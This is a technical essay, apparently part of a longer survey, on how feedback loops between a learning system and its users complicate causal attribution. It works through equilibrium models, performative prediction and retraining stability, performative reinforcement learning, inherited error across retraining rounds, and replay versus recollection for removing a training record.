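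In the loop example, an extra hour of viewing one week raises viewing the next week by η · b = 0.4 hours, entirely through the learner's parameters, θ. An analyst who has the viewing figures but no record of θ could mistake this for users forming a habit. Real learners also have state beyond their parameters. Many training algorithms keep running averages of past updates, so two learners with identical parameters can respond differently to the same record.

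Infrequent records can mislead in a similar way. If the service logs θ and z only every tenth week, an extra hour of viewing in one logged week raises θ in the next logged week by 0.5 · 0.9⁹, or about 0.19. An analyst who mistakes the logged weeks for consecutive ones would conclude that the learning rate is 0.19 instead of 0.5. Boeken and Mooij warn that observing a continuous process only at certain times can invalidate estimates of causal effects and produce the wrong causal graph. A complete log can capture a learner's updates because they happen in distinct steps, but users change their habits between those steps.

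A model with a billion parameters also adds a trillion variables to the equations over a thousand updates, one for each parameter at each update. For the learner, this is mainly a problem of computing power and storage, because developers have the update code and do not have to estimate it. They do have to estimate how users respond, and more computing power cannot make up for missing observations of users.

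Finally, the equations themselves may change. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes ordinary learning, which updates parameters within a fixed causal model, from changes to the model's structure. If users gradually come to trust recommendations more, we can turn b into a variable with its own equation. *TRACE* (2026) handles gradual change by treating the mechanism at each moment as a weighted mix of a few fixed mechanisms, with weights that shift over time. But if the service adds a feature that lets users recommend videos to each other, we need new variables and equations, and old records may contain no data for estimating them.

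### Applications to learning systems

Few researchers have used these frameworks to study a learner's own training loop, and most recent applications are in other fields. Boeken and Mooij's 2026 paper uses the gene ring as its running example, and *ORCA* uses simulated health data. *CausalDynamics* (Herdeanu, Buch and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 5,300 causal graphs for testing methods that infer causes from time series, all drawn from chaotic physical systems and simplified climate models.

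*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) presents a method that could apply more directly. It covers vector autoregressions, in which each variable is a weighted sum of earlier values plus noise, and the loop example can be written in this form. Beretta defines two classes of intervention over time and uses them to forecast the effects of an action and to answer counterfactual questions about the past. A developer could try the method on the logs of a system whose loop is roughly linear, but it would be a poor fit for training a large neural network.

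The closest work on learning systems uses simulations. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models a recommender that repeatedly retrains on users' choices, including some they make without its suggestions. Each score in the model depends on the user, the item and the time. An analyst could therefore replace the recommendation rule in one cycle and rerun the later cycles.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) separates several loops within one system. In one simulation, recommendations gradually changed users' opinions, and the system settled into a polarized state. In another, the system kept updating its record of users' interests, and after 50,000 steps the errors in that record had almost disappeared for one group. Retraining the model also made its data more representative, but this took only a few steps for one group and much longer for the other. These effects are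 easy to separate in a simulation because the researchers chose the equations for users' behavior, whereas the operator of a real service would have to estimate them.

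## Solving the loop as an equilibrium

When a change is permanent, we often care more about where the system ends up than about its weekly path. A cyclic structural model describes only that end point. It drops the time index, keeps one equation for each variable, and requires all the equations to hold at the same time, even though the variables depend on one another in a circle.

In the loop example, θ stops changing when it equals viewing, so the equations become:

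- Learner: θ = z
- Users: z = c + b · θ

With c = 1 and b = 0.8, the only solution is θ = z = 5. This is a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. Weekly noise keeps moving the actual θ around it, but because both equations are linear, the long-run averages of θ and z still satisfy them.

### How the loop multiplies an effect

Suppose the football league adds more matches, and users permanently watch one more hour a week on their own, so c rises from 1 to 2. If users kept seeing the old recommendation of 5 hours, viewing and θ would both settle at 6. With the loop running, the higher θ raises viewing, which raises θ again. The increases of 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on add up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so θ settles at 10.

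For any number of variables in a linear model, we can put the direct effects in a matrix B, where the entry in row i and column j is the direct effect of variable j on variable i. If I is the identity matrix, then:

total effect = (I − B)⁻¹ · direct effect

In the loop example, with θ as the first variable and z as the second, the rows of B are (0, 1) and (b, 0). The rows of (I − B)⁻¹ are (1, 1) and (b, 1), each divided by 1 − b. A rise of 1 in c has a direct effect of 0 on θ and 1 on z, so its total effect is 5 on both. The table shows where the system settles after this and other lasting changes.

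| Lasting change | θ | z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Users watch one more hour on their own | 10 | 10 |
| The same, but users keep seeing the old recommendation | 6 | 6 |
| The service recommends one hour more than users watch | 10 | 9 |
| The service fixes θ at 6 | 6 | 5.8 |

The last two rows show different effects of an extra recommended hour. Fixing θ replaces the learner's equation and breaks the loop, so the extra hour adds only 0.8 hours of viewing. If the service adds an hour but keeps learning, viewing rises by 4 hours.

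The learning rate η does not appear in these equations, so it receives no attribution in an equilibrium model. But η determines how quickly θ moves to the new equilibrium. After c rises, θ takes about seven weeks to get halfway from 5 to 10 if η = 0.5, and about 34 weeks if η = 0.1.

### Deriving the equations from the dynamics

*From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) shows how to derive such a model from differential equations, which give each variable's rate of change. We set every rate to zero and label each resulting equation with the variable whose rate it described. To intervene on a variable, we replace the equation that has its label and leave the others unchanged.

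Without the labels, we could rewrite the loop as z = θ and θ = (z − c)/b, and the solution would still be 5. But if we fixed θ at 6, the rewritten equations would give 6 hours of viewing instead of the correct 5.8, because they use the learner's equation to describe the users.

Mooij and colleagues require the system to approach a single resting point from every starting point, both on its own and under each intervention we want to study. Weights connected by springs meet this condition if there is friction, even when someone holds some of the weights in place. A standard model of rabbits and wolves has a resting point where both populations stay constant, but it fails the condition because populations that start elsewhere oscillate around that point forever.

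Bongers, Blom and Mooij (2018), in *Causal Modeling of Dynamical Systems*, extend the derivation to systems with random influences and several possible resting points. They prove that if such a system settles, the state it settles in solves the derived equations. However, the equations can also have solutions that the system never approaches.

### Equations with no solution or several

If b = 1, the users' equation becomes z = c + θ. With c = 1, no pair of numbers satisfies both equations, and in the weekly version θ rises by half an hour every week forever. With c = 0, every value of θ is a solution, and θ stays where it starts. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2016) uses essentially this pair of cases to show that a cyclic model can have no solution or infinitely many. A model without cycles always has exactly one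 solution, because we can calculate its variables in order.

An intervention can also remove a solution. We can adapt one of their examples to the video service. Suppose b = 1, c = 1, and editors counteract the recommendations by promoting other programs, which changes football viewing by 4 − θ hours. Viewing is then 1 + θ + (4 − θ) = 5 hours, so the model has one solution. If we fix the editors' effect at zero, the equations become z = 1 + θ and θ = z, which have no solution.

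To avoid such problems, Bongers and colleagues define a class of "simple" models. A model is simple if, for any group of its variables and any values of the others, the group's equations have exactly one solution. Fixing variables in a simple model produces another simple model, so interventions and counterfactuals remain well defined. For a linear model, this means that I − B is invertible, and so is every smaller matrix formed by keeping only some variables' rows and columns. The loop example is simple for every b except 1. However, the definition concerns only the equations, so it does not guarantee that the system settles.

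### Equilibria that depend on the starting point

Sometimes the equations omit information that determines where the system settles. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) gives the example of a chemical reaction in which an enzyme binds to a substrate, turns it into a product and releases it. New substrate flows in at a constant rate, and product flows out. The total amount of enzyme, free and bound, never changes. With the reaction rates from the paper's simulation, the substrate settles at a concentration of 0.8 if that total is 1, but at 0.31 if it is 2.

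Setting the four rates of change to zero gives four equations, none of which contains the total, so they have many solutions and do not determine which one occurs. Blom and colleagues prove that no structural causal model of the four concentrations can solve this problem. If we fix any three concentrations, the value at which the fourth settles determines its equation. None of these equations includes the starting amounts, although the undisturbed reaction depends on them.

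Their alternative is a causal constraints model, which lists equations together with the interventions under which each one still holds. For example, free and bound enzyme add up to their starting total unless someone fixes one of them. Without noise, the loop with b = 1 and c = 0 needs a similar constraint, which is that θ equals its starting value unless we fix θ or z. When Blom and colleagues proposed these models, the models had no counterpart to the causal graphs that make structural causal models easy to read.

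### Intervening before or after the system settles

Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, raised a more basic objection. We can let a system settle and then intervene in the model of its equilibrium, or intervene first and then let the system settle. Dash showed that the two orders can lead to different causal models.

Weinberger, in *Intervening and Letting Go*, uses a gas under a movable piston to illustrate the problem. Once the piston comes to rest, the weight on top of it determines the pressure, so heating the gas increases its volume but not its pressure. The equilibrium model therefore has arrows from temperature and pressure to volume. To model pinning the piston in place, we remove the arrows into volume and change nothing else. The resulting model implies that heating still won't affect the pressure, but with the piston pinned, raising the absolute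 temperature by 20% raises the pressure by 20%.

A learner that adjusts toward a target can have the same structure. Suppose the service changes its weekly number of notifications, n, until users watch 10 hours, and users watch c + 0.8n hours. When c rises from 2 to 3, notifications fall from 10 to 8.75 and viewing returns to 10. In data from the settled system, c would appear to affect notifications but not viewing. But if an engineer had frozen notifications at 10, the same rise in c would have increased viewing to 11.

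Weinberger accepts that the order matters but denies that this makes equilibrium models defective. Pinning the piston and letting it go are different actions that lead to different resting states. Neither the free-piston model nor the pinned-piston model can predict what happens when we switch to the other setup by inserting or removing the pin, so Weinberger sees no reason to reject only the free-piston model.

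Bongers and colleagues (2018) trace the conflict to the way Dash derives the equilibrium model. Dash's procedure deletes the equations for a variable that has settled and works out a new causal order from the rest. Bongers and colleagues prove that if we keep every equation and its label, intervening and settling give the same model in either order. In the notification example, setting the rate of change of n to zero gives the equation z = 10, which keeps the label n even though n does not appear in it. Freezing notifications removes this equation, and viewing depends on c again.

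The disadvantage is that an equation like z = 10 does not determine the variable it belongs to. If we held viewing at 9 hours, the service would increase its notifications every week, and the equilibrium equations would have no solution. Bongers and colleagues describe the same problem in a bathtub, where the water level rises indefinitely if someone holds the outflow below the inflow.

This result answers Dash's warning if we know the dynamics and can label the equations. An analyst with only settled data has no labels, so the warning still applies. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, illustrate this with a collection of bathtubs, each with a running faucet and an open drain. A wider drain lowers the water level, but the outflow eventually equals the inflow again. They show that a standard algorithm for learning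 causal graphs, applied to data from the settled bathtubs, produces a graph without a straightforward causal interpretation. They therefore use one graph for statistical dependence and another, which includes the equations, for the effects of interventions.

### What equilibrium data cannot reveal

Data collected after the loop settles can also leave the loop's strength unknown. If we observe only that θ and z are both 5, many combinations of c and b are possible.

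| c | b | Rise in θ if c rises by 1 | Viewing if we fix θ at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.67 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

More weeks of the same data would not help if θ never moved. A single experiment that fixes θ at 6 would distinguish all three cases.

In *Equilibrium Causal Games*, Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026) study a harder version of the problem, in which several variables or agents settle into an equilibrium and the analyst observes them only through unknown sensors. They consider stable linear systems with at least two variables, none of which acts directly on itself. If the analyst does not know which variables interact or how the sensors combine them, passive observation leaves B completely undetermined.

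Pushing the variables up or down by known amounts does not solve this, because the responses mix the properties of the sensors with the interactions between the variables. Dadgostari and Nazemi prove that intervening on a variable's own equation can separate the two, provided the sensors stay the same and the analyst can match their responses across experiments. Recovering the whole system generally takes one such intervention per variable. One fewer is enough only if the variable left out directly influences all the others, as each variable in our two-variable loop does. These counts exclude preliminary experiments that measure the overall responses.

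Developers of a learning system usually face the easier version, because they can read θ directly and vary the recommendations.

### When the equations give the wrong sign

Now suppose b = 1.2 and c = −1. The equations still have exactly one solution, θ = z = 5, and without noise a service that starts there stays there. If c rises by 1, the solution falls from 5 to 0, because the multiplier 1/(1 − b) is −5.

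The weekly simulation, with η = 0.5 and no noise, does the opposite:

| Week | θ | z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 6.05 | 7.26 |
| 10 | 12.97 | 15.56 |
| 20 | 33.64 | 40.36 |

The extra hour of viewing raises θ, which raises viewing enough to push θ up again. From then on, θ grows by 10% a week without limit. The new fixed point at 0 exists, but the service moves away from it. The successive effects (1, 1.2, 1.44, ...) have no finite sum, so the formula's answer of −5 does not describe what happens.

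The market model in the 2018 paper by Bongers and colleagues has the same reversal. In that model, the price rises whenever demand exceeds supply. If a higher price increases demand more than it increases supply, the market does not settle. The equilibrium formula then implies that an increase in demand lowers the price, while in the model it raises the price.

The loop with b = 1.2 is a simple model, so checking that its equations have a unique solution does not reveal this problem. We have to check the dynamics. In the loop example, the distance from the fixed point is multiplied each week by 1 − η(1 − b), the same factor as for the cup final's effect, so θ approaches the fixed point only if this factor is between −1 and 1. If b is greater than 1, the factor is greater than 1 for every positive learning rate η.

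For other values of b, whether θ converges can depend on the learning rate. Suppose recommendations annoy users, so that b = −2. With η = 1, θ overshoots, and its distance from the fixed point doubles every week. With η = 0.5, the distance halves every week. The multiplier is 1/3 in both cases, but it describes the outcome only for the slower learner. Dadgostari and Nazemi similarly show that an equilibrium can be well defined even though repeatedly substituting the variables into their equations diverges. Proving that an equilibrium exists therefore doesn't show that a particular learner will reach it.

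Real viewing cannot grow forever, so suppose users always watch between 0 and 20 hours. With b = 1.2 and c = −1, the service now has three fixed points, at 0, 5 and 20. θ falls toward 0 if it starts slightly below 5 and rises toward 20 if it starts slightly above. If c rises by 1 while θ is at 5, θ moves toward 20, so the long-run effect is +15.

A single record can also have a permanent effect here. If c stays at −1 and θ starts at 5, one cup final that adds an hour of viewing sends θ toward 20. With b = 0.8, the effect of the same match fades.

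### When to trust an equilibrium attribution

An equilibrium attribution applies to lasting changes, and it is reliable only if the system settles both before and after the change. We can test this by nudging θ and comparing the system with an undisturbed copy. With η = 0.5, the effect of a nudge fades if b = 0.8 but grows if b = 1.2. In a system with several fixed points, the test shows only whether θ returns after a nudge of that size. Whether a repeatedly retrained model settles depends on how strongly each version affects the data used to train the next.

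The system also has to settle before its mechanisms change, which is hardest to ensure when the loop has a large effect. If b = 0.98, the loop multiplies a lasting change by 50, but with η = 0.5, θ takes 69 weeks to get halfway to its new level. Users' habits may well change in that time. Large multipliers are also sensitive to errors in b. If b is actually 0.96, the multiplier is 25 instead of 50.

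Comparing only settled systems can create false effects. Bongers and colleagues describe a system with a fixed trait x and an adjustable setting s, which comes to rest only if 2x = s. The systems that settle therefore have x = 0.5 when s = 1 and x = 0.3 when s = 0.6. An analyst who ignored the others would conclude that the setting changes the trait, although x is fixed in every system. Comparing only recommenders that have stopped changing could lead to the same mistake.

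## Fixed points of repeated retraining

Many developers collect data for a while, fit a new model to it, deploy that model and start again, rather than adjusting a deployed model a little at a time. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) study what this routine leads to when each model changes the data for the next. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

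The analysis depends on the distribution map, D, a function from a deployed model to the distribution of data that its deployment produces. D(θ) is the distribution that results from an intervention setting the model's parameters to θ. The map never changes, so deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution. This rules out outside drift and any lasting effect of earlier models.

In the loop example, D(θ) is a distribution of viewing hours with mean c + bθ. Full retraining sets θ to the average of the latest data, which is the weekly update with η = 1. With c = 1 and b = 0.8, a service that starts by recommending 10 hours moves to 9, then 8.2, then 7.56, and approaches the fixed point at 5.

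### Stable and optimal models

A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on record z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining therefore leaves a stable model unchanged.

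An example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers added, shows how the two can differ. Suppose a feature X is either 1 or −1, and a model predicts that an event will happen with probability 0.5 + θX. The true probability is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX, so a higher prediction makes the event more likely. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome.

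The stable model has θ = 0.25. When X = 1, it predicts a 75% chance of the event, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. When X = 1, it predicts 83% and the event happens 77% of the time, but its average loss is lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188. Its more extreme predictions make the event more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the prediction error raises it.

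When X = 1, the event happens 75% of the time under the stable model, but it would happen 70% of the time with θ = 0, so the model itself accounts for 5 percentage points. Comparing the model's predictions with outcomes would not reveal this influence, because they match.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, we can check whether a model is stable using only the data from its own deployment. To check that it is optimal, we have to compare it with every other model, each on the data it would produce. In the loop example, the stable model, θ = 5, is also optimal, because it matches average viewing exactly and the noise is the same for every θ.

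### Why retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which retraining always reaches a single stable model. It depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, s: if two models differ by a distance d, their data distributions differ by at most s·d. The distance between distributions is the least average distance that records have to move to turn one into the other.
- Smoothness, β: if a record moves by one unit, the slope of its loss with respect to θ changes by at most β. The slope must also change at most β times as fast as θ does.
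- Strong convexity, γ: the loss curves upward everywhere, so at a distance r from the minimum its slope is at least γ·r.

Now suppose we retrain from two deployed models that differ by d. Their data differ by at most s·d, so at any given θ, the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most β·s·d. Retraining on the second data set stops where its slope is zero. At that point, the slope on the first data set is therefore at most β·s·d. Strong convexity then limits how far this point can be from the minimum on the first data set:

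distance between the retrained models ≤ (s · β / γ) · d = ρ · d

If ρ is less than 1, every round of retraining brings the two models closer together, so there is exactly one stable model and retraining approaches it from any starting point. In the loop example with loss ½(z − θ)², both β and γ equal 1 and the sensitivity is 0.8, so ρ = 0.8 and the distance from the stable model halves about every three rounds.

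Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, stable models are also close to optimal ones. The distance between them is at most 2·L·s/γ, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change as a record changes.

Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose a clinic treats patients whenever its model predicts at least a 50% chance of illness, and the treatment always works, while untreated patients always fall ill. If the model predicts 0%, nobody gets treatment and everyone falls ill, so the retrained model predicts 100%. Everyone then gets treatment and stays well, so the next model predicts 0% again. No single prediction is stable because outcomes jump at the 50% threshold, which makes the sensitivity infinite. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that such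 thresholds are common in medicine and education, so the convergence condition often fails in practice.

### Beyond the threshold

If ρ is above 1 but finite, and the parameters have upper and lower limits, a stable model still exists, but finding it can be very hard. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the task is PPAD-complete even when ρ is only slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Finding a Nash equilibrium, in which every player in a game responds optimally to the others, is also PPAD-complete.

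How close ρ can be to 1 in a hard case depends on how exact the answer has to be. For a tolerance of 0.001, hard cases exist at a ρ of about 1.07. They can have the same squared loss and linear response as the loop example, but with many parameters that must each stay between 0 and 1. These limits make the problem harder than solving a set of linear equations, because we also have to work out which parameters end up at 0 or 1. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This is a worst-case result, so a particular system with ρ above 1 may still be easy to solve.

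Deploying a mixture, which means drawing a model at random each time from a fixed set, avoids both problems. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the pooled data. At the clinic, a mixture that predicts 49% half the time and 50% half the time is almost stable. Half the patients fall ill, and the mixture's average squared error is 0.255, compared with 0.250 for the best single prediction on the pooled data. This is a weaker kind of stability, because each draw determines whether the patient falls ill, yet both predictions stay near 50%.

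An earlier paper by Farina and Perdomo, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), proves that stable mixtures can be reached for any distribution map. The result covers any learning algorithm whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Drawing at random from all the models such an algorithm has deployed gives a mixture that becomes more stable as the number of models grows. But this can take a very large number of deployments, and deploying a model is often slower and more expensive than collecting data.

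Farina and Perdomo's September 2026 method needs far fewer deployments, roughly d · log(1/ε) for a model with d parameters and a tolerance of ε. This is because each deployment lets it rule out a large part of the remaining space of models. With ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, it needs about 70, compared with about a million for a typical algorithm of the earlier kind, ignoring constants and smaller factors. They also prove that, at high accuracy, no method can do much better in the worst case. If ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the resulting mixture gives a single stable model. The method suits models with few parameters, since one with a billion would need billions of deployments.

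### When the policy changes its environment

A policy update normally replaces only the policy and leaves the situation and reward mechanisms unchanged. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets both mechanisms depend on the deployed policy. A policy is performatively stable if it earns the most reward in the environment that its own deployment produces.

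One of their examples has a single situation and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, the reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for a and 0.5 + 0.2θ for b, with the strength of the response set to 0.2. Always choosing b is stable and gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Choosing a with probability 0.25 raises the reward for b to 0.55 and the average reward to 0.525. This policy is optimal but not stable, because b has a higher reward than a in the environment it creates. Retraining would therefore switch to b entirely, and the average reward would return to 0.5.

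Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the environment responds smoothly and the learner's objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few situations and actions. The size of this penalty seriously limits the result. With ten situations, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, their formula gives a penalty coefficient of about 2 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a penalty that large leaves the rewards almost no influence on the policy. The formula is only a sufficient condition, so retraining may also converge with a much smaller penalty.

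Their model also assumes that the environment responds fully to each policy at once. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets the environment depend on both the current policy and its own previous state, as when users slowly get used to a new recommender. If the same policy stays in place, the environment approaches a limit, and Rank and colleagues define stability in terms of that limit. Data collected soon after a deployment still partly reflect earlier policies. One remedy is to keep each policy in place for several rounds before retraining. If the environment covers half the remaining distance to its limit each round, it is 97% of the way there after five rounds. Rank and colleagues' algorithm also keeps each policy in place for several rounds, but it trains on data from several of those rounds instead of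 only the last. In their simulations, it converged significantly faster than the alternatives.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy instead, because a stable one can earn less reward. Their algorithm deploys pairs of slightly different policies and compares the reward each earns in the environment it produces. In the two-action example, suppose θ is 0.1. Action a then yields 0.48 and b yields 0.52, so ordinary retraining lowers θ. Chen and Huang's algorithm would raise θ, because the policy with θ = 0.11 earns 0.5172 and the one with θ = 0.09 earns 0.5148.

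The algorithm provably gets as close to the optimum as we like if the environment responds smoothly, every situation occurs often enough, and the objective includes a strong enough reward for randomness. However, halving the permitted error takes about 16 times as many policy evaluations, each in the environment that the tested policy produces. In a small simulation, it did better than repeated retraining.

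The two approaches also give an action different amounts of credit. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) compares two agents that approve or reject loans in a simulated population. The ordinary reinforcement-learning agent treats the population's behavior as fixed when it calculates policy updates. The performative agent has a model of how the population responds to its policy, so it also credits each decision with the effects of that response on later applicants and rewards.

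Mixtures help less in reinforcement learning than in prediction. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) distinguishes local from global stability. A mixture is locally stable if no small change to the policy would help, and globally stable if no other policy would do better in the environments the mixture produces. Mandal gives an algorithm that reaches local stability in any environment, but proves that global stability can be impossible even for a mixture.

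The counterexample is a chain of stages, each with one safe action and one dangerous action. The two possible environments differ in which action is safe, and the learner always faces the one in which its policy does worse. Suppose there are two stages and the dangerous action always ends the run. Policies that choose almost evenly at each stage survive about a quarter of the time, and a mixture of them can face each environment half the time. Changing the choice at one stage doesn't help, because it raises survival in one environment by as much as it lowers it in the other. But a policy that always chose the same action would survive every time in one environment and never in the other, for an average of one half. The learner would lose this advantage by deploying that policy, because it would then face only the environment where the policy fails.

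### Errors that pass from one round to the next

Real retraining uses a limited sample, so each new model contains some random error. In a loop, that error also changes the data for the next model. Suppose the service starts at the stable recommendation of 5 hours and fully retrains each week on the average viewing of n users. If σ² is the variance of one user's viewing, sampling adds a variance of σ²/n each week. The error in the previous θ also carries over, multiplied by b. If we measure the variance V in units of σ²/n, we get:

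new V = b² · V + 1

With b = 0.8, V rises from 1 after the first round to 1.64, then 2.05, and approaches 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78. In the long run, 64% of the variance in the current model comes from earlier rounds' samples. An analyst who calculates a 95% confidence interval from the latest sample alone misses this variance and gets an interval that is too narrow. The interval contains the stable value 95% of the time after the first round, but 87% after the second, 83% after the third, and eventually only about 76%.

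Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive the general version for models with many parameters. V becomes a covariance matrix, which describes the errors in all the parameters and how they vary together:

new V = J · V · Jᵀ + Σ

Here Σ is the covariance from the current sample. The matrix J gives how much each parameter of the next model changes when a parameter of the current one changes slightly, and Jᵀ is its transpose. In the loop example with full retraining, J is b. If nobody knows how the data respond to the model, Gao and colleagues estimate J by deploying slightly altered models and comparing the resulting data. They also widen the interval for the stable model to allow for the remaining distance between it and the current model.

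They tested the method in simulations with 10,000 repetitions each. In the education experiment, a model predicts which students will reach a certain level of achievement, and students with low predictions are more likely to receive a program that encourages them to see ability as something they can develop. The program affects achievement, which then becomes training data. The student profiles come from an existing dataset, and a neural network fitted to it simulates the outcomes. Each round provides 2,000 new observations.

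In the language-model experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a router to choose between a fast and a slow mode of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for mathematics and commonsense questions. For each question, the router picks a mode five times, and the mode that gives the best answer becomes the training label. A router that favors the slow mode generates more slow answers, so the slow mode is more likely to become the label. Each round uses 10,000 observations. They also simulated a lending market with mild and strong feedback.

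The table shows how often nominal 95% confidence intervals, or confidence regions when there were several parameters, contained the stable model. The size of J measures how strongly each model affects the next.

| Experiment | Size of J | First model only | Retrained, current error only | Retrained, inherited error included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, mild feedback | 0.01 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
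| Lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Education | 0.13 | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Language-model routing | 0.07 | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The intervals based on the first model do badly because they are centered on the result of one round of training rather than the value that repeated retraining leads to. Inherited error matters only in the strong lending loop. In the education and routing experiments, J is so small that including it changes almost nothing. In the loop example with b = 0.13, inherited error would increase the variance by less than 2%. The 76% coverage at b = 0.8 comes from a much stronger loop than the one in either experiment. The size of J indicates whether correcting for inherited error is worthwhile.

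### When early records decide the outcome

If there is no unique fixed point, early records can have permanent effects. The Pólya urn is a simple model of this. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. We repeatedly draw a ball at random, return it, and add another of the same color. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

At any time, the expected final share of red equals its current share. If the first draw is red, the urn then contains two red balls and one black, so the expected final share is 2/3, compared with 1/3 if the draw is black. The color of the first draw changes the expected final share by 1/3. Before the hundredth draw there are 101 balls, and the color of that draw changes the expected final share by only 1/102. The records of the two draws have the same form and the same update rule, but the first has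 34 times the effect.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues use such urns to study software that decides where to send police. Each color stands for a neighborhood, and each ball for a recorded crime. An officer goes to a neighborhood with a probability equal to its share of the balls, and any crime the officer discovers adds another ball. If both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the final split of patrols is random, with probabilities that depend only on the initial balls. Starting with ten balls of each color makes an extreme split less likely, but the system still doesn't learn that the rates are equal.

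Ensign and colleagues prove that if the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one neighborhood and 11% of visits to the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols. This result follows from the small difference in crime rates and the decision to record only crimes that officers discover, not from the early records. But the process is very slow. As the records grow from a thousand to a million, the ratio of the first neighborhood's records to the second's falls by only about half. Over any realistic period, early records would still have a large effect on how patrols are split.

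Crimes reported by residents weaken the effect, because they enter the data no matter where the officer goes. Suppose residents' reports follow the same 10% and 11% rates. If discovered crimes have 90% of the weight and reported ones 10%, the second neighborhood ends up with 62% of patrols, although it has 52% of the crime. With equal weights, it gets 54%. Ensign and colleagues show that including reports does not by itself remove the distortion, but that correcting the data before they enter the system can.

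These results come from a simplified model with two neighborhoods and one officer, who always discovers crime at its true rate. They show that a runaway loop can occur without biased policing, but not how much such a loop contributes to the patrol pattern in a real city.

### What a fixed point can attribute

When ρ is below 1, the effect of any single record fades, so the stable model must be attributed to causes that act in every round, such as the loss function, the kind of model, and how people respond to the model.

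Suppose the developer adds a penalty of 0.1 · θ² to the loss to keep recommendations low. If viewing stayed at 5 hours, the penalty would lower θ only to 5/1.2, or about 4.17. With retraining, lower recommendations reduce viewing, and θ falls to 2.5. The penalty thus lowers θ by 2.5 hours, three times its effect on fixed data, because the loop multiplies the effect of any lasting change. Developers sometimes add such penalties to make retraining converge, and this one lowers ρ from 0.8 to 0.67. But it also changes which model retraining converges to, so it is one of the causes of the result.

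We can't determine from the stable model which rounds or records led to it. If ρ is below 1, a different history would have led to the same model, so we don't need that information to describe its long-run behavior. In the urn with equal crime rates, every split of patrols is a fixed point, so we need the record of early draws, as well as the equations, to explain why one neighborhood gets 70% of the patrols.

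## Freezing later data or letting the learner collect it again

Equilibrium models describe lasting causes, but a single record's effect depends on what the learner does next. After removing a record by setting its weight w to 0, we can either keep all later data as they were (replay) or let the changed learner collect its later data again (recollection). Rege's *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (April 2026) defines both, works out the difference between them, and proves when we can calculate the result of recollection from logged data.

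### Two answers for the same record

If the cup final in the loop example had not been played, users would have watched 5 hours in week 0. That matches θ, so the week's record would have left θ unchanged. Removing the record therefore has the same effect on θ as canceling the match.

| Week | Rise in θ due to the record, replay | Rise in θ due to the record, recollection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
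| 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.3645 |

Under replay, the service that never learned from the final still trains on the recorded viewing of 5.4, 5.36 and 5.324 hours. Each update replaces half of θ with data that are the same with and without the record, so the difference in θ halves every week. Under recollection, that service recommends less football, users watch less of it, and the difference shrinks by only 10% a week. Three rounds after the first update, the effect under recollection is almost six times as large as under replay.

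Replay gives the smaller number because it keeps the extra viewing in weeks 1 to 3 even though the final caused it. Without the final, users would have watched 5 hours in each of those weeks, so replay trains the service on data it would not have collected. If b were 0, viewing would not depend on the recommendations and the two methods would give the same number.

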